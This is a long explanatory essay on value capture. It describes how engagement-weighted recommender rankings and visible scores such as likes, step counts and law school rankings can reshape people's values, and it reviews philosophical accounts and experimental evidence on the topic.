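# Value Capture by Algorithmic Systems

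## Values, scores and ranking systems

Value capture, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, occurs when a person takes on a ready-made, usually simplified value from outside and lets it govern their choices without adapting it. Step counts, citation rates and follower numbers are typical candidates. Apps that rank content and count reactions show users such measures every day, which raises the questions of whether these systems change what people care about and, if they do, whether anything is wrong with that.

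In an invented case, a photographer joins an image-sharing app because she loves the craft. She posts pictures of the harbour near her home, struggles with difficult light, and enjoys the occasional comment from a stranger who knows about lenses. The app shows a count of likes under each picture. Her sunsets get many likes and her faces get more, but her studies of wet rope and rust get few. Two years later she chooses what to shoot by how many likes she expects it to get, and she has stopped photographing rope. Nobody forced her or lied to her, and she would sincerely tell a friend that a good picture is one people respond to. The case raises the question of whether that value is her own.

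Its outside origin doesn't settle the question, because her love of the craft also came from outside, perhaps from a teacher or a library book. To answer the question, we need some account of what a value is and of what the app was doing during those two years.

### Values, desires and preferences

A desire is a pull towards something. It can pass in a minute, and the person may think it silly, as the photographer does when she wants to check the app at two in the morning. A preference compares options. She may prefer tea to coffee, or one crop of a photo to another, and she need not think the preferred option is better. A value is something she treats as worth pursuing and uses to judge her choices and desires. She has nothing to explain when a desire fades, but when she falls short of a value she tends to criticise herself or look for an excuse.

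*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values more broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". That definition suits a survey for designers, but it leaves out the role values play in judgement, since someone can sincerely consider music important and never base a decision on it.

Philosophers disagree about which of a person's motives are most truly their own. Harry Frankfurt looked to desires, Gary Watson to evaluative judgements and Michael Bratman to long-term plans, as Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. On Watson's view, the photographer could crave likes the way a smoker craves a cigarette and still not value them. Her sincere reply to the friend suggests that she does value them.

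A value governs someone's reasoning in a domain when it largely determines which options come to mind, which facts count as reasons, and what the person later regards as success. Two years ago, the photographer would notice the rope on the quay, wonder whether the low sun would bring out the fibres, and stay until she had the picture. Today she sees the same rope and walks on because it has no bearing on her count of likes. Entirely different values may govern her friendships and finances. A value can also influence someone's work without governing it, as when a photographer finishes two prints to her own standard and then posts the one likely to get more likes.

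Software that learns from taps and pauses has access to very little of this. A tap on a picture of a sunset is fair evidence that she preferred it to the pictures around it, that evening and at that place on the screen, but weak evidence of what she values.

### How a feed gets its order

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content or products for each user, often without a search query. The companies that run these systems have broad goals, such as revenue and customer retention. Those goals don't specify which item to show a particular person now, a choice the software makes every few seconds, so engineers give it something it can count. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines engagement as any measure that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, and treats it as a proxy for the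 company's larger goals. Clicks, viewing time, likes and replies all qualify.

The system first makes a quick pass to select candidate posts, because examining every post in detail would take too long. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that under the 2023 code for X, formerly Twitter, the candidate pool held roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed.

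A machine-learned model then predicts how this user would respond to each candidate. Engineers put almost no psychology into the model, and no theory of what makes a good photograph. It finds patterns in past behaviour. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's simplified account, it bases each prediction on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Users count as similar chiefly when they have engaged with the same things. By the essay's arithmetic, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos generates data on more than half a million of them.

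The model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each kind of response. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report on the code that the platform X released in January 2026, lists 15 kinds, running from likes and replies to blocks, mutes and reports. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the products:

total = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

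The system then sorts the candidates by total score. Suppose two posts, X and Y, compete for the top of the photographer's feed, and a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post X | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post Y | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.35 |

Post Y comes first, although she is twice as likely to like post X. With equal weights of 1, post X would have led by 0.11 to 0.08. The order flips as soon as a reply counts for more than two and a half likes. (The probabilities here are generous. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, by the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's figures, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%.)

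The photographer is the same in both orderings. Only the weights differ, and somebody at the company chose them. Li and Gao likewise treat predicting responses as a forecasting task, and deciding how much each response is worth as "a judgment made by the platform". They add that a weighted sum lets any response substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that will provoke no conversation can still reach the top on quick taps alone.

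The ratio of 1 to 10 is realistic. In August 2026 the platform X published weights of 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying a post's link, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, which was 27 times that of a like. Companies adjust these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* when the first version of the code appeared. By early December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code.

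People easily misread such weights. In the August release, a report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, so some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Past reactions can still matter indirectly, since the 2023 model took engagement history as an input. Rare responses also need large weights to make much difference. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a picture and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, then at the August weights the like adds 0.05 to the total and the copied link adds only 0.02.

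Platforms usually adjust the sum. According to JOPR's description of the August code, X reduces the total to 75% for a post from an account the viewer does not follow. It reduces the total to 62.5% for a second post by the same author, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Facebook multiplied its totals by a measure of how close the user was to the person posting. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay interprets this as a deliberate move away from maximizing engagement, in which the company gave up some immediate response in the hope of long-term satisfaction that its software could not measure.

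Targeted advertising uses the same kind of prediction. The software estimates how likely a user is to click on an ad or buy the product, and chooses ads accordingly. Stray and colleagues note that companies often rank posts and ads with separate systems that have different objectives, so the photographer's feed may combine the results of two optimisations.

### The number on the screen and the number in the code

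The app shows the photographer her likes, followers and streak (the number of consecutive days on which she has posted). Each is a metric, a standardised numerical measure, and becomes a score once the app presents it as a verdict on how well she is doing. The ranking system maximises a different quantity, which the app never shows her. Depending on the company, it may be viewing time, clicks, sales or a weighted mixture.

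Publishing code does not necessarily reveal that quantity. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the platform's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, back from the finished timeline to the components that produce it. They found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release did include ranking weights, but few photographers will go looking for them.

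A score and a ranking system's hidden objective could each change a person's values, but in different ways. She can read a score, compare it with last week's and make it her aim, even on an app that lists posts strictly by date. She cannot adopt the hidden objective as an aim because she does not know what it is, but it could still change her values through the posts the system shows her. For example, seeing a thousand saturated sunsets may alter what looks good to her, even if the page shows no scores. Whether either process is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or misdirects a person's reasoning, is a separate question.

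Distinguishing the two routes matters for interpreting evidence as well as for theory. Hiding like counts interrupts the first route but leaves the second unchanged, while switching to a feed ordered by date does roughly the reverse. We can therefore learn little about one change from an experiment on the other. Stray and colleagues similarly warn against equating social media with its recommender systems, since its effects also depend on how an app displays content and which actions it offers.

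In practice the two kinds of number interact. A like count depends on how many people saw the picture, and on an algorithmic feed the ranking system largely decides that. Say the app shows the rope picture to 200 people, of whom 10 like it, and a sunset to 5,000, of whom 150 like it. The rope picture has the higher rate of likes, 5% against 3%, but the photographer sees 10 likes against 150 and concludes that people prefer the sunset. Even the percentages aren't a reliable comparison of the pictures, because the system selected both audiences for their likely interest. Real distributions are uneven enough to make such conclusions unreliable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that on TikTok an account's most viewed video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median one, and that no one has found a way to predict reliably which post will become popular.

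The two numbers can also diverge. A user of the platform X who worked for likes in the summer of 2026 was pursuing one of the responses the company weighted least. Her app may be similar, and she could spend two years learning to raise a count that has little effect on who sees her work.

The companies themselves treat their metrics as provisional. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and lurid thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to ranking by expected viewing time, so a video that people abandoned after a minute counted for only a minute. The engineers had a purpose beyond clicks, even if it was largely commercial, and they replaced the measure when it served that purpose badly. The photographer once treated her likes the same way. She took them as a rough sign that a picture had worked, and could overrule them when she knew the rope study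 was the better photograph. After two years, she no longer uses any other standard by which she could judge the count wrong.

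## Nguyen's definition of value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, sets three conditions for value capture, and the photographer meets all of them:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit expression of some value. It is typically simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That expression, in unmodified form, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in the relevant domain.

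The photographer's love of her craft took in light, texture, patience and the company of people who know about lenses, and she would have struggled to put it all in a sentence. When a value is simple from the start, a score has less to displace. Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, takes an example from Nguyen's *Games* (2020), a book on games as an art form: learning a language is a fairly clear goal, so points in the language app Duolingo can track it with little loss. Nguyen observes in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* that an image-sharing app can narrow even the ambition of someone who joins to become popular, because people can understand popularity in many ways and the app displays only a few measures of it.

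Nguyen concentrates on metrics because they are the starkest case, but he allows other explicit expressions, so a company motto or a list of approved achievements could presumably qualify. The expression must be visible to the person, which includes the like count but excludes the ranking system's hidden objective.

An expression dominates when it governs reasoning in its domain rather than merely influencing it. "Unmodified" means that the person uses the expression as they found it. The photographer cannot change how the app counts a like, but she could change how she uses the count. If she paid attention only to likes from the dozen photographers she most admires, she would have made her own standard from the app's data and would no longer be a clear case of value capture.

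The paper opens with a story about a relative of Nguyen's who went on holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley. Both friends wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The story also shows that the extent of a person's value capture depends on the "relevant domain", a term he leaves undefined. A Fitbit owner who lets the step count determine only how she exercises is captured in that one domain, whereas John and Shelley also let it determine how they spent their evenings.

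Nguyen also offers a simpler definition, in which a person or group adopts a value from outside as their own without adapting it to their context. This version is easier to remember but too broad. A man who absorbs his neighbour's fondness for tidy hedges would meet it, even if the neighbour never put the idea into words and the man gives it little weight compared with shade and birds' nests. The three conditions exclude him because the value was never explicit and does not dominate his other concerns.

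### What changed between 2020 and 2024

Nguyen's book is mostly about play, where people take up goals only until the game ends. He warns that people may come to expect the clarity of game goals in ordinary life and oversimplify their lasting values. According to Ridge, the book's idea of value capture included the claim that simple values displace richer ones and that this makes the person's life worse. The paper on Twitter already leaves that claim out of the definition, and Nguyen says in a note that his views have matured since the book. The 2024 definition also omits the claim, explicitly includes groups and people whose values are still forming, and adds the requirement that the expression take over unmodified.

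The 2024 definition drops the older version's clause about worse lives, so whether someone is captured and whether it harms them are now separate questions. Under the older version, nobody could be both captured and better off, and an observer had to work out how a person's life would otherwise have gone before identifying a case. Ridge describes a drinker at high risk of alcoholism. Ideally she would have the occasional glass of wine, but she does better under a crude rule of never drinking at all. An app called Nomo counts sober time to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone. If that count comes to govern her choices about drink, she is captured under the 2024 definition, whether or not this does her good. Ridge thinks it can. Nguyen himself now calls capture a trade-off and denies that it is always wrong. He has also changed his account of the harm. In *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2021),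 a talk with the same title as the later paper, he described it as damage to autonomy. He now describes it as having values that fit a person badly.

### Willing adopters and thoughtless ones

Many people buy a Fitbit because they want a step count to motivate them to get out of the house, and they understand roughly how it will do so. Nguyen still counts them as captured if the step count comes to dominate their reasoning, since he means to include dominance that someone established "knowingly and consensually". He compares this kind of consent to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where the user agrees to all the terms and cannot change any of them.

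Value capture can also be forced. Suppose a sect brainwashes a man into measuring his worth by the size of his donations, and he does so for years. He is captured, just as the willing Fitbit owner is, although he, unlike her, has been wronged. If he later reworks the idea into a generosity of his own, giving time to his neighbours and money to whom he likes, he is no longer captured, even though he was brainwashed.

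For the same reason, most of what people learn to love from each other falls outside the definition. A friend talked Nguyen into jazz, especially the thrill of watching someone improvise live. He used her enthusiasm as a way in, then slowly found out what moved him in the music. He suspects that she would have been very disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she did. Similarly, a child might absorb her family's religion without thinking about it, then adjust it to her own temperament as an adult. Neither person needed to reflect when adopting the value to avoid capture, because both later adapted it to themselves.

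The definition has more trouble with someone who adopts a value carefully but changes nothing. New rock climbers usually try to move up an agreed scale of difficulty. Nguyen did this, was miserable, and started looking for elegant climbs that he could do with as much control as possible. Other climbers, he notes, flourish on the scale. Suppose one of them tries it for a year, asks herself whether it suits her, and keeps it unchanged. Read literally, she counts as captured under the three conditions. Yet she has followed Nguyen's advice to live under a value for a while and check it against experience. Reading "unmodified" as "never tested in this way" seems better, because it would exclude her but still include John and Shelley.

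### Early and late, in words and in practice

Value capture can happen before or after a person's values have settled. In what Nguyen calls replacement cases, a metric displaces a settled value, as happened to the photographer. In shortcut cases, the person is still working out what to care about and adopts the ready-made value to avoid that work. An example is a fifteen-year-old who joins the same app before she knows what she likes in a picture and learns what to like from the counts. Researchers would find her case harder to detect, because if they compared people's values before and after joining, she would have no earlier value to compare.

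Capture also varies in depth. Nguyen calls it wholesale when people come to describe the value itself differently, such as someone who entered a career for joy and now cares only about money. The photographer's capture seems to be wholesale, since she told her friend that a good picture is one people respond to. In application capture, people describe the value as they did before but use the metric to judge whether they are living up to it. Nguyen imagines an academic who would say at any point in his career that he cares about truth, wisdom and understanding. But he judges an article's success by its citations and the rank of the journal, and he writes his next article to resemble the ones that scored well. A questionnaire about values would detect wholesale capture but not the academic's, because his sincere answers would stay the same.

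Groups can also be captured. A philosophy department may agree that it most wants to foster curiosity, and then base its daily decisions on student evaluation scores because they are clear and available. This looks like application capture at the group level, and it could happen even if each member still judged their own teaching by whether students asked better questions. Nguyen extends the idea to loosely organised communities that share values but cannot act as one body.

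His larger example, from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about their rank, although no concrete rewards depended on it. This lack of rewards makes the case better evidence of value capture than most institutional cases, where a higher rank brings money. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government may want a high rank for the prestige, which is useful.

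### Following a measure without capture

Nguyen accepts the use of simple measures. For example, he wants to be healthy in a sense that is hard to put into words, which includes feeling good in his body and losing the clumsiness from too many hours at a laptop. Nobody can consider all that while deciding whether to take the stairs, so he might aim at a step count. After a few months, he asks whether he is happier and his body works better. Depending on the answer, he keeps the Fitbit, adds other goals or stops using it. The step count determines what he does on most days, but it is a controlled proxy, a simple stand-in that never dominates the richer value.

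The same goes for a would-be activist for immigration reform who studies the law school rankings. She knows that a degree from a highly ranked school will give her influence, but she also wants to learn how to do activist work, so she compromises and turns down the highest-ranked school that would take her. She treats the ranking as one reason to weigh against others. If her main aim had become to attend the highest-ranked school possible, she would be captured.

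People can be completely absorbed in a game's goal for a few hours without value capture. In a 2026 podcast interview, Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen repeats his former adviser Barbara Herman's distinction between a goal and a purpose. When she invites friends over for cards, the goal is to win but the purpose is to have fun. The players try hard to win until the last hand and then stop caring. Some people treat social media the same way, chasing likes for an evening as they might chase points. Nguyen doesn't think this lastingly changes their values, but he thinks it is unfair to other users, who take the posts as sincere.

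Resentful compliance is harder to classify. Nguyen recounts how Disney put up scoreboards for its laundry staff, showing each worker's name in green, yellow or red according to how fast they washed and folded. Productivity soared, injuries rose, and workers began to skip bathroom breaks. They said the scores strongly motivated them, but they resented this and called the system the "electronic whip". They would count as captured if a metric only had to dominate their behaviour. But they went on judging the scoreboard by their own standards and found it hateful, which John and Shelley seem never to have done with their Fitbits. The laundry workers are better described as under pressure, because the scores gave them a powerful desire but not a value, in the previous section's terms, and because they had reason to worry about what management did with the names in red.

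### Value swamping

In all these cases, someone else made the measure. Nguyen uses a separate term, value swamping, for cases in which people help specify a shared value on a large scale that then dominates their reasoning. The other conditions are nearly the same as for value capture.

Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised example from his own university. Staff from across the humanities met to defend their departments against budget cuts. They wanted the humanities to thrive, and they needed a few clear demands to put to the administration, which a changing set of representatives could track for years. They settled on a quick 5% increase in the number of humanities posts and a long-term project to raise the representation of people of colour on the faculty by 20%. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and varied intellectual interests among new staff. Everyone in the room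 may have cared about creativity, but it stayed off the list because nobody had a usable measure of it.

The participants argued over the targets and approved them, so nobody outsourced anything here. The loss came from scale. People who don't share a background can agree only on what all of them can understand and check, so a large group will tend to drop whatever takes local knowledge to recognise. Swamping leaves more room for tailoring than capture does, because a group can at least fit its targets to its own experience. An institution's metric fits poorly both because outsiders make it and because they make it for use at scale.

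It is unclear how much a person must contribute before capture becomes swamping. Suppose the photographer's app let its members vote on a new scoring formula. If it had a few hundred members, each might have real influence on the outcome. If it had ten million, her vote would give her hardly more control over the formula than she has now.

### The law school rankings

Nguyen's favourite evidence that value capture occurs comes from American law schools, which the magazine US News & World Report ranks. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2007) treated these rankings as a case of reactivity, people's tendency to change their behaviour when someone measures it. They later expanded the work into a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), for which they interviewed students and administrators and studied online discussions among law school applicants.

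Before the rankings, as Nguyen reports their findings, applicants often read about a school's mission, visited it and talked to people there. Some schools concentrated on academic research, some on corporate practice and some on serving poor or neglected communities, so choosing between them made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the magazine began to publish its list, most applicants based their choice mainly on it. The ranking formula gives the most weight to the grades and admission-test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that kept to an unusual mission therefore fell in the rankings and promptly lost donations and student interest. Most schools abandoned their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

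Nguyen interprets the administrators and the applicants differently. A dean who chases rank may care about legal education as much as before and be responding to a perverse incentive, since a fall of ten places would hurt the school. The dean might be captured too, but the behaviour can be explained without capture. Applicants also face incentives, because employers look at rank, but according to Espeland and Sauder, most seemed to care about the rankings directly. They assumed that the point was to get into the best school and that the list determined which school was best. Many of them were presumably in their early twenties with no settled idea of what they wanted, which would make theirs a shortcut case.

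The evidence for a change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for a change in values. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?*, treated rank as a signal and documented its effects on the decisions of students and schools. Admissions data can't show whether applicants' values have been captured, because applicants who are only calculating the career benefit of rank may apply in the same way. Applicants who tell others online to take the higher-ranked offer may likewise be expressing a value or passing on career advice. Studying applicants who gain nothing from rank, perhaps because a family firm has already promised them a job, would be more informative. If they still gave up the school they liked best for one three places higher, career incentives would not explain the choice.

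### Goodhart's law

The rankings also illustrate Goodhart's law, which people easily confuse with value capture. In its popular form, the law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a law school gives its unemployed graduates temporary jobs in the library just before the annual count. The employment rate rises but becomes a less reliable guide to applicants' prospects. The dean may have ordered this reluctantly and still care about the graduates as much as ever, so a measure can get worse without anyone's values changing.

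John and Shelley's values seem to have changed even though, as far as anyone knows, their Fitbits counted steps as accurately on the last day of the holiday as on the first. The two problems can occur together, and each can make the other worse, since people who have come to care about a number for its own sake may care less about how they raise it. The problems need different remedies, though. Auditors could make the employment rate informative again by stopping the trick with the library jobs. That would not help an applicant who no longer asks what she wants from a law school, and it might make her trust the list more.

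### Telling application capture from a controlled proxy

Two Fitbit owners can both walk 10,000 steps a day and sincerely say they do it for their health, even if one uses the step count as a controlled proxy and the other has undergone application capture. On an ordinary day, neither an observer nor the company that holds their data could tell them apart.

The difference between a step tracker's owner who is in control and one who is captured should appear when steps and health conflict. If a knee starts to hurt, the owner in control rests it or goes swimming, and accepts a low step count for the week. Nguyen's examples of capture include people who pursue step counts "even when it hurts their knees." Someone who skips a walk because the tracker's battery is flat and the steps won't count may be captured, but she may also have bought the tracker because she knew she wouldn't walk without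 it.

If a person has never revised a measure, that is weak evidence of value capture, because the measure may have served her well all along. Revision is also difficult on an app. Nguyen points out that Twitter built its metrics into the system, so a user who finds that likes are a poor guide to good conversation cannot adjust them. She can ignore the count, use her own standard alongside it, or leave.

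Regular reviews are better evidence, provided that the person conducts them in terms of the richer value. The academic in Nguyen's example might ask every January whether his work has advanced understanding, and answer by adding up his citations. He would look reflective but still be captured, because he would be using the metric to check itself. Asking for exceptions helps, because someone in control of a proxy can usually name a bad day when the number was high, or say that their best article was hardly cited, and explain why.

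People can also lose this control and later regain it. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. The Tanner Humanities Center, reporting on a February 2026 event with him, describes value capture as a gradual process in which people internalise proxies as if they were their own values. In the Center's podcast interview, he admits that he often slips into thinking that his job is to publish in prestigious journals, and then has to step back and ask whether he wants that. A researcher who observed someone only once could therefore classify them as captured or not depending on the timing, and would need to follow people for months, through several occasions when the number and the value diverged.

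## Why people adopt a score as their value

People can use a metric without adopting it as a value. John and Shelley could have checked their step counts on their Fitbits and still gone to the opera, and academics can quote their citation counts in a grant application and then ignore them. Nguyen thinks people often have to use metrics in this way to deal with institutions, so he asks why anyone goes further and internalises them. He proposes that people trust numbers because they are easy to process, that a clear goal is a relief, and that a shared score makes it easy to justify oneself to others.

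Most experiments relevant to these proposals record what people do in the minutes or hours after a number appears. As with the law school applicants, people may change their behavior in response to incentives rather than because their values have changed. The display may also have influenced them without their noticing.

### Easy numbers

Many people trust numbers simply because they are numbers. Nguyen accepts that some of this trust comes from the prestige of science, but he also attributes it to cognitive fluency, which is how easy or hard it feels to process information. People are more likely to accept ideas they find easy to process. This is a reasonable shortcut, since they usually process information more easily in fields they know well. But it also makes them more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, or one in a more legible font. Everyone is familiar with numbers, so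 an applicant may trust a law school's rank more than her own sense that another school would suit her.

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested a closely related idea in 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 participants. In one, 1,000 people chose between a $400 hotel with five stars and a $100 hotel with three. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% in the second. The effect size, Cohen's *h*, was 0.38, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

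Another experiment shows how using numbers shifted people's choices. Two thousand people chose which of two engineers to promote, one more likely to advance in the company and the other more likely to stay. The researchers gave each likelihood either as a percentage or in words, and told participants which percentage each phrase stood for.

| Given as a percentage | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
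|---|---|
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

People gave extra weight to a quality when it was the only one expressed as a number. They had no general preference for numbers or words, since choices hardly differed between the first two rows.

The researchers attribute this mainly to ease of comparison. In a choice between two public projects, they wrote some scores as 75/100 and 25/100, and others as the equivalent but awkward 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, 84.1% of people chose the project with the greater community benefit when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With the awkward scores, the difference reversed, and the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%. The effect was also stronger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but mathematical skill made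 no detectable difference.

These results support only part of Nguyen's explanation. He attributes the fluency of numbers to familiarity, but the effect also appeared when percentages were compared with letter grades, which are also familiar. The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* list familiarity among the explanations that the experiments ruled out. Familiarity might still add to the effect, but the effect doesn't depend on it. Chang and colleagues also did not settle whether people trust numbers more, as Nguyen claims, because someone can give a price too much weight without believing it any more firmly than a row of cash symbols.

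In the experiments, people's choices depended on which information appeared as a number. Switching the number from cost to travel time clearly changed which restaurant people chose, but it made no statistically significant difference to what they said mattered more. When the researchers asked 500 people, 72.4% said cost mattered more if cost was shown as a number, and 76.4% said so if travel time was. This looks like a brief version of application capture, except that nobody had to keep using the number afterwards. Incentives alone do not explain the behaviour. In one experiment, participants hired a worker and earned money for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. Scores on a maths game predicted trivia performance better than scores on a game about angles. When only the angles scores appeared as numbers, participants relied on them more and earned 6% less.

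This could explain how likes first entered the photographer's decisions. She can see that 150 is more than 10, but she has no unit for how well low sun brings out the fibres of a wet rope. The count may influence her even when she is considering only one picture. When Chang and colleagues showed people only the expensive hotel, 72.4% would book it if its rating was shown as a number, compared with 40.2% if its price was. But these findings concern a single decision, and the photographer went on caring about the count for two years.

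### The relief of a clear goal

Nguyen's second explanation comes from his work on games. A player knows what to aim for and, when the game ends, exactly how well she did. Outside games, Nguyen has to choose between working today and taking his children to the aquarium, with no common unit for comparing them. Someone who adopts a metric as a real goal gets some of a game's clarity in ordinary life, but has to accept a simpler goal.

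Nguyen's main example is Twitter, which scores each remark by likes and retweets, and each person by followers. By contrast, he observes, we don't usually leave a party with a ranked list of the best conversationalists. Software can also turn scores into new ones, as when Fitbit averages daily steps into weekly results and then ranks friends on a leaderboard. Nguyen stresses that displaying points only invites users to adopt them as a goal. To get the pleasure, a user has to accept that goal, at least for a while.

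Nguyen disagrees with Jane McGonigal, who argues in *Reality Is Broken* (2011) for bringing the design of computer games into everyday life. She thinks that points and steady feedback can make dull tasks enjoyable. Nguyen replies that they motivate people by changing the goal of the task. On social media, a like usually records a first impression, since few people go back weeks later to like something that has stayed with them. The number of likes also doesn't measure how deeply anyone responded. When teaching, Nguyen sometimes says things that he expects to reach only one or two students, and he is content with that. Someone who pursues likes has a reason to leave such remarks out.

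In six experiments, published as *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin of Duke University found that counting an activity made it less enjoyable. According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, 105 students coloured shapes for ten minutes. Those who received a running count coloured more shapes, but less creatively, and enjoyed it less. In a second experiment, 95 students recorded their thoughts about walking over a day. Etkin offered one group a pedometer, and all but four accepted. The other group wore one with its display taped shut, supposedly to test its comfort. Students who could see their steps walked further but enjoyed it less.

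Etkin then repeated the walking experiment with 100 people and told some of them to check the display only if they wanted to. Of these, 71% later said they had checked it regularly. As before, people who could see their step counts walked further and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

This is a problem for the idea that people adopt scores for pleasure, although Nguyen has a possible reply. Etkin's walkers saw only a count, which doesn't tell anyone when they have succeeded, whereas a Fitbit sets a daily target. Nguyen also claims the pleasure only for people who adopt the goal, and some of her walkers may never have done so. An experiment that gave one group a count and another a count with a target would help to test this reply. People may also expect more from a count than they get. In two online experiments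 with 331 people, *Living by the numbers* found that people anticipated more motivation to get fit or cut their carbon footprint when they tracked themselves in numbers. That expectation could lead someone to put on a tracker even if the walks then turned out to be less fun.

Etkin's reading experiments bear more directly on values. She had 310 people read for eight minutes, after describing the reading to some as fun and to others as useful and educational. A page count reduced enjoyment except among people who had heard that the reading was useful. This suggests that a count reduces enjoyment most when people do something for its own sake, as the photographer did. In a follow-up with 236 people, Etkin removed the count after eight minutes and had everyone read for two more. Those who had seen a count now read less than those who never had. They may have come to treat pages as the point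 of reading, but they may also have been more tired, since people generally read more while the count was shown.

Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object to the experiments because Etkin paid her participants, the tasks other than walking lasted ten minutes at most, and nearly all the ratings of enjoyment or interest were close to neutral. An effect on mild interest in colouring shapes may not carry over to something a person loves. Flora and Brown also object that people within each group often varied more than the groups differed, in several cases more than twice as much. A ratio above two means a standardised difference below 0.5. Effects of that size are common in psychology, so the variation is a reason to expect exceptions but not to dismiss the finding.

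Their own evidence is weaker. They surveyed 34 keen cyclists, 94% of whom used a bike computer. On a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 the maximum, a group at a training camp in Mallorca rated its effect on their enjoyment at 4.93, and members of an Ohio triathlon club rated it at 6.0. The survey had no comparison group, and cyclists who disliked the numbers may have stopped using a computer years earlier. It does show that some people measure an activity for years and still say they love it. No one seems to have published a direct replication of Etkin's experiments.

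On balance, her results show changes in behaviour and enjoyment. Payment doesn't explain these changes, because nobody earned more for colouring more shapes. But enjoying an activity is different from valuing it, since a person can find practising the piano tedious and still think it worthwhile.

### Likes and streaks as rewards

People tend to repeat whatever brings them a reward, so likes might also change behaviour by a simpler process than any Nguyen proposes. *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examined 12.7 million tweets and 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. The researchers also ran two experiments, with 240 people in total, in which they controlled the feedback, and the results supported the same conclusion.

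*A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) examined the timing of more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. In the paper's model, people learn how quickly rewards usually arrive. When likes come in fast, people miss more by waiting, so they should post again sooner. The posts fitted this pattern, and an experiment with 176 people on an imitation platform confirmed that likes influenced behaviour in this way.

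Both studies show changed behaviour, but an incentive alone could explain it. A campaigner who wants to reach more people will use likes to learn which posts spread, and may write angrier posts without caring about likes in themselves. Models of reward learning also describe rats pressing levers for food, so a model's good fit to the data doesn't show whether someone uses likes to judge what is worth posting. The photographer might post sunsets out of habit and still consider the rope study her best work.

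Streaks are harder to explain by incentives. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) reports seven studies of how people respond to logs of their own behaviour. People were more likely to continue an activity when the log highlighted an unbroken streak than when it highlighted a broken one, even if they had done the same amount. Silverman and Barasch concluded that people treat keeping a logged streak as a meaningful goal in itself. The effect weakened when people could repair a broken streak.

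Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a changed value, because the log gave people a goal they would not otherwise have had. Still, someone can want to keep a streak going this week without letting it govern how she thinks about the whole activity. If the photographer posts a hurried picture at 11.50 p.m. to save a 200-day streak, we would also need to know whether she counts the day as a success to tell whether her values had changed.

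### Explaining oneself to other people

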